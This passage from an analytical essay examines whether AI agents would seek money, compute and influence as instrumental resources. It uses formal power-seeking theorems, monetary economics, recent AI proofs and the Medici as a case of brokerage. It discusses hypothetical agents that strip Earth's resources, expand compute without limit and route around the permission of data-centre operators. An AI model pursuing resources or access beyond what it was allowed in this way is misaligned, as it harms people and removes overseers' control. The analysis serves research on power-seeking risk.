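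## Money as a passage to many outcomes

In the coin example, having money is a single state. In a more realistic model, each state includes where the agent is, how much money it has, what else it owns and who else is there. An agent with 50 euros in Lyon is in a different state from one with 50 euros in Prague, and it enters another state when it buys lunch. Because "having money" covers a vast number of states, we can't ask whether most routes pass through it, as we did in the coin example. We can instead compare two states that differ only in the agent's balance.

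### What a larger balance adds

Suppose the agent can throw money away whenever it likes without losing a step, and nobody treats it differently because of how much it has. Economists call this free disposal. An agent with 50 coins can then throw away 30 and do whatever an agent with 20 would have done. It can reach everything the poorer agent can reach, just as quickly. For any goal that doesn't depend on the balance itself,

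best total reward with 50 coins ≥ best total reward with 20 coins

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the general form of this argument. Extra options can't lower the best value an agent can expect, as long as the old options remain available, keep their value and require no more resources than before.

Unlike the theorems about most goals, this result holds for each goal separately and at every discount rate. It also doesn't require counting final states, so it still holds if those states are regrouped in any way consistent with the goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* similarly argues that if money, energy and compute make an agent more effective at whatever ends it sets itself, acquiring them counts as gaining power, which gives some support to the claim that many different agents would acquire resources.

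The result is also weak because it holds even if the extra 30 coins make no difference. It can fail if other people react to wealth. A robber may pick out the richest traveller on the road, and by then it is too late to throw the money away. The result also doesn't cover goals about the balance itself, such as a monk's wish to own nothing.

Most importantly, the inequality compares agents that already have their money. An agent at the start of the coin example must first earn the coin, which takes a step and rules out good A. For one in ten patient goals, earning the coin is not worthwhile. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that acquiring a resource may also change the environment or provoke a response, and that the calculation should include these effects.

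### When to stop earning

Suppose a shop sells goods for one coin, two coins, three coins and so on, so that each additional coin brings one more good within the agent's budget. The agent wants only one good. Each good's reward is an independent draw, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. As before, the best of n affordable goods is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so one more coin adds

(n + 1)/(n + 2) − n/(n + 1) = 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))

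With nine coins, a tenth adds an average of only 1/110 across all goals. The tenth good is the favourite for one goal in ten, and those goals gain 1/11 on average while the rest gain nothing.

Now suppose that each coin takes a step to earn, that only the good itself brings any reward, and that the agent finds out how much it likes the goods only when it enters the shop. It therefore has to decide in advance how long to work. Another coin is worth the wait if

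γ × (n + 1)/(n + 2) > n/(n + 1)

which simplifies to

(n + 1)² < 1/(1 − γ)

The agent has no reason to earn more than nine coins at a discount rate of 0.99, or more than 99 coins at 0.9999, so even a very patient agent stops at a modest sum.

It stops so soon partly because a good can be worth at most 1. Suppose instead that the chance of a good being worth more than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. More than half of all goods are then worth less than 1.5, but one in 10,000 is worth more than 100. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The table compares the average value of the best affordable good under the two assumptions.

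| Goods the agent can afford | Values spread evenly between 0 and 1 | Heavy-tailed values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 17.7 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 56.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, quadrupling the number of affordable goods roughly doubles the value of the best one. The agent now has reason to earn up to 49 coins at a discount rate of 0.99, and up to 4,999 at 0.9999.

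With heavy tails, one in ten very patient goals still favours earning the tenth coin, but the amount those goals gain changes, and so does the amount of work or delay an agent should accept to earn it.

The assumption that the agent wants only one good matters just as much. Suppose ten goods cost one coin each, the agent wants all of them, and their rewards add up. It buys its favourite first, so with evenly spread values the first coin adds 10/11 on average, the second 9/11 and the tenth 1/11, a much slower decline than when it wants only one good. If an agent wants as many paperclips as possible and their price never changes, every coin is worth the same to it.

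### A model with resources built in

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, gave resources a place of their own in a formal model. They divide the universe into regions, each of which is in some state, and give the agent a pool of resources. Each step works as follows:

1. The agent assigns parts of its pool to different regions, and can leave some of it unassigned.
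2. In each region, it chooses one of the actions that the assigned resources make possible.
3. Each region moves to a new state, which depends only on its old state and the action there.
4. The actions use up, preserve or produce resources. What they leave or produce, plus the unassigned part, becomes the new pool.

After some number of steps, the agent stops acting in every region. Its utility is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states, and it chooses a plan that maximizes this sum. Resources can include knowledge as well as physical things. For example, the agent may need a furnace, or the knowledge of how to build one, before it can turn ore into steel.

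Regions affect one another only through the pool. This lets Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask whether an agent would interfere with a region whose state it doesn't care about. Their central theorem has four conditions:

- The agent gives every state of the region the same value.
- The region offers a "cheap lunch", which is a plan that never uses up the resources it needs and at some point produces new ones.
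- The cheap lunch doesn't need anything that the agent is using elsewhere.
- The new resources arrive in time to support a plan for the other regions that does better than any plan without them.

If all four conditions hold, every optimal plan takes resources from the region. This is because the agent can combine the cheap lunch with the better plan elsewhere, while a plan that takes nothing from the region can't do better than the best plan without the region's resources.

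For example, suppose a coin lies in a field that the agent doesn't care about. Without the coin, the best it can get is good A, worth 0.6. With the coin, it can buy good G, worth 0.9, so every optimal plan includes picking up the coin. A further theorem covers agents that care somewhat about the field. If leaving the field undisturbed is worth at most 0.2 to the agent, it still takes the coin, because 0.9 is more than 0.6 + 0.2. If leaving the field undisturbed could be worth 0.4, the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent takes the coin.

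Without the condition that the new resources are useful, Benson-Tilsen and Soares can prove only that at least one optimal plan takes them, and another optimal plan may not. The proof is the free-disposal argument again, since the agent can leave extra resources unassigned.

The model leaves out most of what makes earning money a difficult choice. Only the final state matters, so a plan is no worse for taking a century of work. The agent acts in all regions at once, so work in one region never takes time away from work in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate "cheap lunches" with solar panels, which later return the energy used to build them. But the paper's formal definition excludes solar panels, because it requires every action in the plan to preserve its resources, and building a panel uses up energy first. A job that requires buying a train ticket to the interview fails the definition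 for the same reason.

They also write that rational agents will tend to seize all available resources, but the theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something. The stronger claim is closer to true in their example, the Bit Universe, where each region contains the same number of bits, m. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently ruins it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, weighted by how much it cares about each region. If one region has no weight and the others start with at least m zeros between them, every optimal plan burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If the region has some weight, the agent leaves at most one 0 there and burns the other 0s or turns them into 1s.

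This agent can almost always use another unit of energy. An agent that only wanted one particular bit to be 1 would need a single unit and would have no reason to strip a whole region. How much an agent takes therefore depends on whether more resources keep letting it achieve more of its goal, as with the paperclips.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest thinking of one region as the part of the universe where humans live. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that its plants and other biomass hold roughly 100 million more. They argue that anyone who expects a powerful AI to leave Earth alone has to show that taking Earth's energy as well would use up more resources than it yields, and that pointing to the much larger supplies in space isn't enough. This is a fair demand if more energy would always help the AI achieve its goal.

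In the model, the same reasoning applies to trade. Some writers had argued that intelligent machines would cooperate with people because trade is useful for most goals. But an agent in the model trades only as long as trade brings in more than force or other means would. Money is therefore an unusual resource, because it is of little use once nobody is left to sell anything, whereas energy taken from a stripped region remains usable.

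Turner objected that the model assumes too much about resources. He asked what resources are, and why an agent's utility function must depend on them. I think the second question doesn't apply, because utility in the model depends on the states of the regions, and resources matter only for what they let the agent do. The first question is harder to answer. Benson-Tilsen and Soares start with a list of resources and a rule for what each one makes possible, so their model can't explain why the list should include a banknote but not an expired bus ticket. They then show that an agent will take a useful resource if it can do so without giving anything up. They admit that their theorems will look trivial to anyone who already finds Omohundro's argument obvious.

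### Why people go through money

Economists' explanation for this also shows why money can be a bottleneck as well as a hub. In barter, two people trade only if each has what the other wants. *Liquidity* (Lagos, Rocheteau and Wright, 2017), a survey of monetary theory, explains why this is usually called a double coincidence. It is a coincidence if you like what I have, and a double coincidence if I also like what you have.

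Suppose there are 100 goods. You make one and want another, and everyone you meet makes a different good from yours and wants one that they don't make. If makers and wants are spread evenly, one person in 99 has what you want, and one in 99 of those also wants what you have, so you would need 9,801 meetings on average to barter. If everyone accepts money and has enough of it, you need about 99 meetings to find a buyer for your good and another 99 to find a seller of the one you want. Going through money adds a step, but it takes about a fiftieth as many meetings as barter.

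Carl Menger, in *On the Origins of Money* (1892), described how people could arrive at this route without a law or an agreement. His central idea is that goods differ in how easily their owners can resell them at the going price. Someone who has to sell corn or cotton at short notice may lose only a few pence, while someone who has to sell astronomical instruments or Sanskrit manuscripts will do far worse. The owner of a hard-to-sell good can therefore gain by swapping it for something easier to sell, even something they don't want, much as an agent gains by earning the coin. The owner hasn't reached the final object of the trade, but "draws nearer to that object." Others see that this works and copy it, until everyone accepts the most saleable goods.

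Starr (2000) points out in *Why is There Money?* that people use money even when a double coincidence of wants would let them trade directly. Supermarket cashiers use money to buy their groceries, car workers to buy their cars, and professors at the University of California to pay their children's fees there, although each could in principle trade their work directly for what their employer sells.

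In Starr's model, there is a separate trading post for each pair of goods, an idea that goes back to the economist Léon Walras:

number of trading posts for m goods = m(m − 1)/2

If each pair of goods has its own trading post, 100 goods require 4,950 posts. Each post buys at a lower price than it sells at, and the difference is what it charges for its services. If one of the goods serves as money and every trade goes through it, only 99 posts are active.

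Suppose the trading post where people swap shoes for bread takes 10% of the value, while the posts that trade shoes for money and money for bread take 1% each. A shoemaker who goes through money loses only about 2% in total, so the direct post has no customers. If busy posts can operate more cheaply, each new customer adds to the advantage of using money. Starr shows that such savings can explain why an economy ends up with a single money, even when it is common for two people to each want what the other has.

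The unused posts are like the slower direct route in the coin example, which most agents ignored. A shoemaker could still trade shoes for bread, so money isn't a strict bottleneck for bread, but going through money is better for most goals because the alternatives take more effort.

Taxes come closer to a strict bottleneck. Starr (2017), a later lecture also called *Why Is There Money?*, uses them to explain why fiat money has a price even though it is useless in itself and nobody promises to exchange it for anything else. The government accepts fiat money in payment of taxes, which guarantees that it is worth something. The government also spends a lot of it, so the posts that trade goods for fiat money are busy and cheap to use, which gives everyone else a reason to use them too.

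### Which good becomes the hub

If people accept money because others do, its place as a hub depends partly on what people expect others to accept. Kiyotaki and Wright (1989), in *On Money as a Medium of Exchange*, analysed this with three goods and three types of people. Type 1 people consume good 1 and make good 2, type 2 people consume good 2 and make good 3, and type 3 people consume good 3 and make good 1. When two people of different types meet with goods they have made themselves, only one of them wants what the other has, so they can trade only if someone accepts a good they don't consume.

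People meet in pairs at random and can store only one item at a time. Suppose good 1 is the easiest to store and good 3 the hardest. Type 2 people, who want good 2, will then trade good 3 for good 1, because good 1 is easier to store and type 1 people will give them good 2 for it. Good 1 becomes money, and type 2 people become middlemen who carry it from its makers to its consumers.

Type 1 people have a harder choice. If they keep good 2, they can get good 1 only from a type 2 person who happens to be carrying it, which is one meeting in six. If they swap good 2 for good 3, they can get good 1 from any type 3 person, which is one meeting in three. But good 3 costs more to store. Bonetto and Iacopetta (2019), in *A dynamic analysis of nash equilibria in search models with fiat money*, give the condition for type 1 people to refuse it:

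extra storage cost / (rate of meetings × benefit from consuming good 1) > 1/3 − 1/6

If the extra burden of storing good 3 is small enough, some traders accept it as well, and two goods circulate as money. A good that is harder to store can therefore be worth holding because it is easier to trade.

Storage costs don't always determine which goods people accept. Lagos and colleagues report that in a version where good 2 is the cheapest to store, two patterns of trade can be stable at the same costs. Everybody accepts good 2 in one pattern, while some people refuse it in the other. An agent that knew every physical fact about such an economy would still need to know what other people accept to tell which good was the hub.

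Fiat money depends even more on other people. In a simple model where each person holds at most one unit, Lagos and colleagues show that a seller who expects everyone else to accept money should accept it too if

r ≤ α × σ × (1 − A) × (u − c)/c

Here r is the seller's impatience, α the rate of meetings, σ the chance that the seller wants what the other person makes, and A the share of people who already hold money. The benefit of consuming a good is u, and the cost of making one is c. With one meeting a day, σ of 1/99, half of people holding money and u twice c, the limit on r is 1/198. The seller accepts money only if a day's delay reduces the value of a future purchase by no more than about half a per cent. As with the coin, an agent that is too impatient won't take the detour.

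If sellers expect nobody else to accept money, none of them should take it, however patient they are. Lagos and colleagues point out that this outcome is always possible for fiat money. Kiyotaki (1992), in *Acceptability, Means of Payment, and Media of Exchange*, argues that whether people accept an object as money depends more on social convention than on its properties, although they won't accept one that is especially costly to hold. Bonetto and Iacopetta cite a textbook example from Moscow in the late 1980s, where some people preferred payment in cigarettes to roubles.

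People can also trade without money. Everyone can make things for whoever wants them, and stop giving to anyone who doesn't do their share. Lagos and colleagues show that if people always find out who has failed, this form of credit works whenever money does, and works better, because buyers never go without for lack of cash. Money is useful when people can't commit to doing their share and others can't reliably track what they have done. This fits the observation that large societies use money and small traditional ones often don't. An agent with a good enough reputation may get much of what it wants without earning money first.

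*Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) criticises the tradition that follows Kiyotaki and Wright for treating money only as a medium of exchange. It finds that these models present money mainly as a commodity that solves the problems of barter, and that fiat money does not fit this view well. The criticism is serious for explaining where money came from, but it matters less for predicting what an agent can get with money today, which depends mainly on whether sellers accept it.

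### One balance for many banknotes

Money is also fungible, meaning one unit is as good as another. If an economy had 100 banknotes, an agent with ten of them could be holding any of about 17 trillion sets, and a model could represent each set as a separate state. If goals were spread evenly over those states, most would favour some particular collection of serial numbers, and the goods for sale would hardly matter.

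Nobody models money by tracking individual notes. Two sets of ten notes buy the same things, and hardly any goal distinguishes between them, so by the test for merging states, recording only the balance loses almost nothing. Merging all the states in which an agent owns ten paintings would be much riskier, because both buyers and owners care which paintings they are.

Sellers usually accept a coin without asking where it came from because, as Lagos and colleagues note, they care only about whether others will accept it later. A single balance would still leave out details that matter for some goals. A collector may want a note with a rare serial number, and a charity may insist on spending a donation as the donor intended.

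### Where the passage narrows

Rules and customs limit what real money can buy, and Menger lists political and social restrictions on exchange among the things that make a good hard to sell. Votes, court verdicts and friendships are mostly not for sale, and people who try to buy them often get something else. If most of the outcomes an agent's goal might concern are like these, money is a hub for only a minority of them.

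The other limit is that sellers have to exist and want the money. Banknotes would buy nothing near Alpha Centauri, to use Turner's example, but they can also become useless on Earth. If all the sellers in the coin example stopped accepting coins, the agent could only keep its coin forever, and the coin's POWER would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, even though the agent and the coin were unchanged. Payment processors can have a similar effect on a single customer by refusing to serve them.

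A large fortune also buys less per coin than a small one when the buyer's own purchases push up prices. Menger observed that owners can sell some goods in almost any quantity at the going price, while others fetch less and less as the quantity grows. Similarly, some goods cost more per unit as an agent buys more of them. Suppose the first unit costs one coin, the second two, the third three and so on, because each seller is more reluctant than the last. Ten units then cost 55 coins and twenty cost 210, so the agent needs almost four times as much money to get twice as much. An agent that wants as many units as possible therefore gets diminishing returns from money, unlike in the paperclip example.

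The free-disposal argument still holds if prices merely rise with the amount bought, because a rich agent can buy a small amount at the price a poor agent would pay. The argument fails if sellers can see an agent's balance and charge richer agents more for the same thing. An agent may then get a better deal with 20 coins than with 50, unless it can get rid of the extra 30 before the seller names a price.

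## Compute, as a thing to trade and as a means to think

An agent can rent out a computer for money or run other programs on it. In both cases the computer is an object in the environment, much like the coin. But an agent also uses compute to think, and the power-seeking theorems don't model that. They describe agents that already follow an optimal policy, so further calculation could not improve their choices.

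Turner and colleagues used optimal policies to stand in for "highly intelligent agents" and left the policies learned by real systems for future work. In the resource model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the agent also takes the best of all feasible strategies. Resources make more actions available to it but don't help it work out which ones to take.

Both papers mention a machine imagined by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. It tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, and turns the Earth into supercomputers to speed up its search. An optimal agent would have no reason to do this. If it can type and a proof exists, some sequence of key presses writes out the proof, and an optimal policy starts typing it immediately.

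A modeller can get around this by removing the keyboard and adding an action such as "run a proof search on n computers", which is more likely to succeed as n rises. This makes computers useful objects again, but the agent still knows the best number of them without calculating. To account for the time that thinking takes, the model needs an agent that doesn't yet know its best action and uses up time finding it.

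### The value of a calculation

The statistician I. J. Good used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility while counting the cost of one's own deliberation. In *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this into a way for programs to decide when to stop searching and act. In simplified form,

net value of a calculation = expected value of the choice after it − expected value of the best choice without it − cost of the delay

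Suppose an agent can have good A, which it knows is worth 0.6. A quick calculation has told it that good B is worth either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances, and a longer one would settle which. If the agent has to choose now, it takes A, because B is worth only 0.5 on average. If it does the longer calculation first, half the time it finds that B is worth 0.9 and switches. On average its choice is then worth

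½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.75

which is a gain of 0.15. If the calculation takes one step, the gain outweighs the delay at discount rates above 0.8, which is 0.6 divided by 0.75. On a computer twice as fast the calculation takes half a step, and the limit falls to 0.64. An agent with a discount rate of 0.7 would therefore think before choosing if it had the faster computer, but not otherwise.

Now suppose B is worth either 0.5 or 0.1. The agent can still learn B's exact worth from the longer calculation, but it takes A either way. The calculation only delays the choice, so a faster computer is no use here.

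A longer search shows how the value of compute levels off. Imagine a shop with a practically unlimited number of goods, whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The agent needs one step of calculation to work out how much it would like a particular good, and it can buy any good it has already assessed. If the best one so far is worth x, another assessment is worth the wait when

γ × (1 + x²)/2 > x

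because (1 + x²)/2 is the average of whichever is better, x or the new good. The table gives the results for a discount rate of 0.99.

| Goods the agent can assess per step | It buys the first good worth at least | Goods assessed on average | Steps spent on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.868 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 10 | 0.956 | 23 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.986 | 71 | 0.7 |

With a faster computer, the agent searches further and still finishes sooner. The second column also shows the discounted value of the whole search to the agent at the outset. The first tenfold increase in speed adds 0.09 to this value, and the second adds only 0.03. With heavy-tailed values, the gains would shrink more slowly, as they did for money. The agent's POWER would be close to 1 with all three computers, because POWER assumes that the agent already knows which good it would like best.

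An environment model can also describe this agent if each state records what the agent has worked out so far and the agent's actions include "calculate". The number of final states then depends on how finely the states record the agent's calculations. The agent also has to decide which calculation to do next, and that decision takes calculation too. Russell and Wefald dealt with this by quickly estimating how useful each calculation would be.

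### Minsky's machine and the actual proof

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. A day later, the developers and users of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

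*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, in which he steered the work towards combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and Claude then "far outpaced" him. His timeline of advances runs from 6 October to 16 November.

Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much compute the proof took. Grey Enlightenment (2026), in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan*, guesses that it was at least 1,000 times what the blogger used for his own much smaller maths project, which cost him $1,300. The guess rests partly on Alpöge's statement that an unpublished draft in ordinary language was more than 250,000 pages long. But Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke. The draft is actually 60,000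 pages long, and he expects most of it to turn out to be unnecessary, so its length is a poor guide to how much compute the proof needed.

The fastest program for checking the proof took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, according to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026). An agent that already knew the proof could therefore confirm it on one large server. Almost all the compute must have gone into finding the proof and writing it in Lean, which models of optimal agents leave out.

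In August 2026 an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic reports that, as a by-product, the attempt showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros the hypothesis concerns lie where all of them would if it were true. The previous bound was 41.6%. *Anthropic Searched the Riemann Hypothesis Using 31M Output Tokens* (2026) puts the attempt at 31 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes. According to Anthropic, the technique behind the new bound cannot lead to a proof, so pursuing it for longer would not have settled the hypothesis.

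The second search was for a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's system solved it in September. About 10,000 agents ran at once for 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens, about 4,200 times as many as in Anthropic's August attempt. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates that the search took 6.5 × 10²³ operations and cost $2.7 million. If one chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, that is about 5,000 chips for 88 hours. A search a hundred times as large, spread over the six weeks of Alpöge's timeline, would need about 45,000 chips, fewer than the largest data centres have.

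So proving the Riemann hypothesis didn't take anything close to a planet's resources. Minsky's argument still holds, because his machine doesn't know in advance how much searching it will need. Mowshowitz notes that in July, forecasters still expected a proof in the 2040s. An agent that cares about nothing but the proof has a reason to double its computers even if that only raises its chance of success from 98% to 99%, since it values nothing else that would make it stop. It might also keep them running after it had a proof, to rule out an error in the checking, like Bostrom's agent that keeps counting its 32 paperclips.

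At OpenAI, people decided how much compute each problem got, and they had other uses for it. When the agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the researchers concluded that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved agents to it from other problems. That is roughly what Russell and Wefald's rule recommends. The goal also mattered, because the $1 million prize for Navier–Stokes is less than the search cost, so an agent that only wanted money would have left the problem alone. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize and presents the result as evidence of how quickly its systems are improving.

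### Workers, training and income

Compute resembles money most when an agent uses it to run AI workers. Binder estimates that when an AI system can do a task, it typically uses about 3 × 10¹² operations for each second a person would need to do it. On that estimate, the chip in the earlier calculation does the work of about 130 people. For nine open problems that AI has solved, not counting Navier–Stokes, Binder puts the average cost at $110. He compares this with about four and a half months of full-time research by a person, which he considers a low estimate for such problems. The $110 covers only successful attempts and excludes the cost of training the model.

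Thompson (2026), in *We lead MIT’s FutureTech program on the economics of AI*, argues that firms will give work to AI when it is cheaper than a person, not as soon as a demonstration shows that it can do the job. Slashdot's *AI Delivers 'Zero Financial Payoff' To Most Companies, Economist Says* (2026) quotes the chief economist of the asset manager Apollo Global, who sees no financial payoff from AI in American companies outside the technology sector. Someone who rents out chips earns money whether or not the customers profit, but only as long as those customers expect a benefit.

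Computing time also differs from money because nobody can save a chip's idle hours for later. The agent in the first example therefore has to choose, at each step, between thinking and renting out its computer. If it is very patient, it should do the longer calculation unless the rent would buy more than 0.15 of extra value.

Training is the use of compute that has no counterpart in the coin example. Developers who spend compute on training get a model that may need less searching afterwards, whereas an agent that spends its coin gets a new good but is no better at choosing. OpenAI was still training its model during the Navier–Stokes effort and switched the agents to a better version when one became available.

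### Other routes to the same result

By the strict definition, compute is a bottleneck for a result only if every route to that result requires compute. That may not be true even of the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it, and Mowshowitz reports that Masullo himself says it has many problems. If it can be repaired, a person with hardly any compute could have reached the same result, though after more than a decade of work.

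Other results have a slower route of this kind. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) includes an estimate that people would need 132,800 hours to put the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean by hand. OpenAI's system did it in 17 hours. As with the slow route to goods B to J, hardly anyone with enough compute would choose the manual route.

Ideas can also replace compute, and whether compute helps at all often depends on them. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI and a competing team that included Alpöge both relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's September effort began with all the open Millennium Prize problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, but solved only Navier–Stokes.

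Better software can get much more work out of the same hardware. In Sutherland's records, a second program took 27 minutes and 42 seconds on 80 threads to check the Riemann proof. If the threads were equally fast, the quicker program used less than a tenth of the processor time. In the table of shop searches, a program ten times as efficient has the same effect as ten times as many chips, and whichever the agent gets first makes the other less valuable. In other cases, better software makes chips more valuable. If no known program can do a job, extra chips don't help with it until somebody writes one.

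### What has to come with the chips

Compute is also of little use without several other things. In the simplest case,

chips in use = the smallest of: chips available, chips the power supply can run, chips the agent may use

An agent with 1,000 chips and power for 600 gains nothing from another 1,000 chips, because what it lacks is electricity.

This has little to do with how much each item costs. Electricity was probably a small part of the cost of running so many agents, although The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* attributes that cost to the enormous amounts of electrical power they need. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 5,000 chips running for 88 hours use about $66,000 worth of electricity, or about 2% of Binder's estimate. But the chips can't run without it, just as good J was out of reach without its licence.

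A search also needs a way to recognise success. In training, this usually comes from data, such as examples of good answers. In mathematics, Lean can check a proof however strange it looks, so a system can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Generating more wedding plans doesn't help much if nobody can tell which is best. Compute used for thinking is therefore a better hub for goals with checkable results than for others, although an agent can still sell compute to pay for help with those other goals.

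Permission can be the scarcest of these requirements. OpenAI's agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet, but the company kept them isolated and monitored, and people chose their problems. When the researchers gave priority to Navier–Stokes, fewer agents worked on the other Millennium Prize problems, although the supply of chips and power had not changed. For an agent in that position, the approval of whoever runs the data centre is a bottleneck for compute, unless the agent can rent chips elsewhere.

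## Influence and institutional access

Whoever grants permission to use a data centre has influence over an agent that needs it, and over everyone else who wants the same chips. The agent's position and the grantor's can both be drawn as junctions, but on different kinds of diagram. On a map of states, a junction is a situation the agent can be in, such as holding an office, a licence or an account, and the routes are the agent's possible futures. The junctions in a social network are people or organisations, and the routes carry other people's messages, goods and favours. A broker is someone whom others go through to reach one another.

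The theorems about hubs and bottlenecks concern states. Being a broker is a hub state only if the broker can use other people's dependence on it to bring about outcomes it chooses.

### What a gatekeeper can charge

Suppose only one employer in the coin example pays in coins, and nine in ten patient agents need to work for it. If it can refuse them, it can demand part of whatever they later get and use that for its own goals. If the law makes it hire everyone at a fixed wage, just as many agents work for it, but it can achieve no more than before.

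What a gatekeeper can charge also depends on the next best route. Suppose a customer can avoid the gatekeeper by a route that takes k steps longer. The customer will pay only if what remains after the toll is worth at least as much as the whole good k steps later:

largest toll, as a share of the good's value = 1 − γ^k

A one-step detour limits the toll to 1% at a discount rate of 0.99, and a 100-step detour limits it to 63%. With no detour, the only limit is that the customer may settle for good A. The gatekeeper's betweenness is the same in all three cases because it counts only the shortest routes. To judge a broker's influence, we also need to know the length of the detours.

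### The Medici

The Medici family, which took control of Florence in 1434, is a well-known example of a broker. In *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, Padgett and Ansell (1993) identified 215 families in the city's political elite and had data on marriage or business ties for 92 of them. The researchers coded nine kinds of tie, including marriages, partnerships, bank jobs, loans and friendships.

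Wealth doesn't explain which side a family took. Median family wealth was 20,874 florins in the Medici party and 21,053 among their opponents, the oligarchs. Network position predicts this much better. Padgett and Ansell grouped families that had similar ties to outsiders, and found several groups whose only regular link to the rest of the elite was through the Medici. Of the families in these groups, 93% joined the Medici party. Of all the others, including those that stayed neutral, 59% joined the oligarchs.

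Padgett and Ansell also measured how strongly each party's betweenness was concentrated in one family. The scale runs from 0, where all families have the same betweenness, to 1, where every tie leads to a single centre. The Medici party scored 0.36 for marriages and 0.43 for economic ties, while the oligarchs scored 0.18 and 0.20.

A small version of the marriage network, often used in teaching, has 15 leading families and 20 links. On average, the Medici lie on 52% of the shortest routes between two other families, compared with 25% for the Guadagni and 10% for the Strozzi. The strict test for a bottleneck is whether removing a family leaves others unable to reach each other. Removing the Medici disconnects 35 of the 91 pairs of other families (38%), while removing the Strozzi disconnects none.

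But these figures depend on which families the network includes. Starnini's *Centrality* uses a larger set and gives the Strozzi a betweenness of 0.35 and the Medici only 0.26. Similarly, the choice of which states to list can change which one looks like the hub.

The Medici's supporters could have reduced their dependence by forming ties with one another, but they rarely did. The Medici married into old patrician families from other parts of the city. Their business partners were mostly newly risen families, many of them neighbours, whom the patricians looked down on and seldom met. The sociologist Ronald Burt calls such a gap between groups a structural hole.

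The difference mattered in the final confrontation. The oligarchs' leader, Rinaldo Albizzi, told his supporters to bring their troops to a square, but only some came, and others drifted away after talking to one another. The Medici's supporters turned out immediately, even though Cosimo de' Medici, the head of the family, was in exile in Venice.

Holding office was not a bottleneck for Cosimo's kind of control. He held Florence's highest post for only three two-month terms in his life. His only other offices were a year as a banking official and a few commissions.

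The 93% probably overstates how well the network predicts loyalty. The lists of party members come from the work of the historian Dale Kent, who identified Medici supporters mainly from letters to and from the Medici, so families with ties to the Medici were more likely to be listed. Partisans also make up a larger share of the 92 families than of the elite as a whole.

The case does not show that agents seek such positions, either. Padgett and Ansell argue that the party formed around Cosimo before he realised what he could do with it. They also deny that he had any overall ranking of his goals as banker, patriarch and politician, which a reward function would provide.

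### Control over payments and data

The most important hubs between countries are often companies or cooperatives. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines SWIFT, a cooperative near Brussels through which banks send each other payment instructions. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

SWIFT itself gained little freedom from this position, and the hub's influence went largely to governments that had legal power over it. In 1997 the European Commission treated SWIFT as a monopoly that had to give open access. SWIFT refused to hand over data to an international anti-money-laundering body in 1992 but gave in to the US Treasury after the attacks of September 2001. The Treasury was hard to resist because SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia. In 2012 an EU ban forced SWIFT to disconnect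 Iranian banks, and lifting that ban became one of Iran's priorities in the nuclear negotiations.

Farrell and Newman distinguish two uses of a hub. A government can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. Both require suitable institutions as well as jurisdiction. The EU had jurisdiction over SWIFT but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it could act only when its member states agreed. On the internet, the United States collected data on a huge scale but mostly didn't cut others off. It lacked the legal tools to make technology companies do so, and successive governments thought an open network served American interests.

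Some markets have no such hub. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, which has too many suppliers for anyone to control it from a single point.

When a state uses a hub against others, it gives them a reason to look for alternatives. Before the First World War, Britain dominated the world's undersea telegraph cables, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. After the United States excluded the Chinese company ZTE from its supply chains, China's government reconsidered its dependence on foreign chipmakers. In 2018 American pressure led SWIFT to drop Iranian banks again, this time against the EU's wishes, and European politicians began to discuss payment channels of their own.

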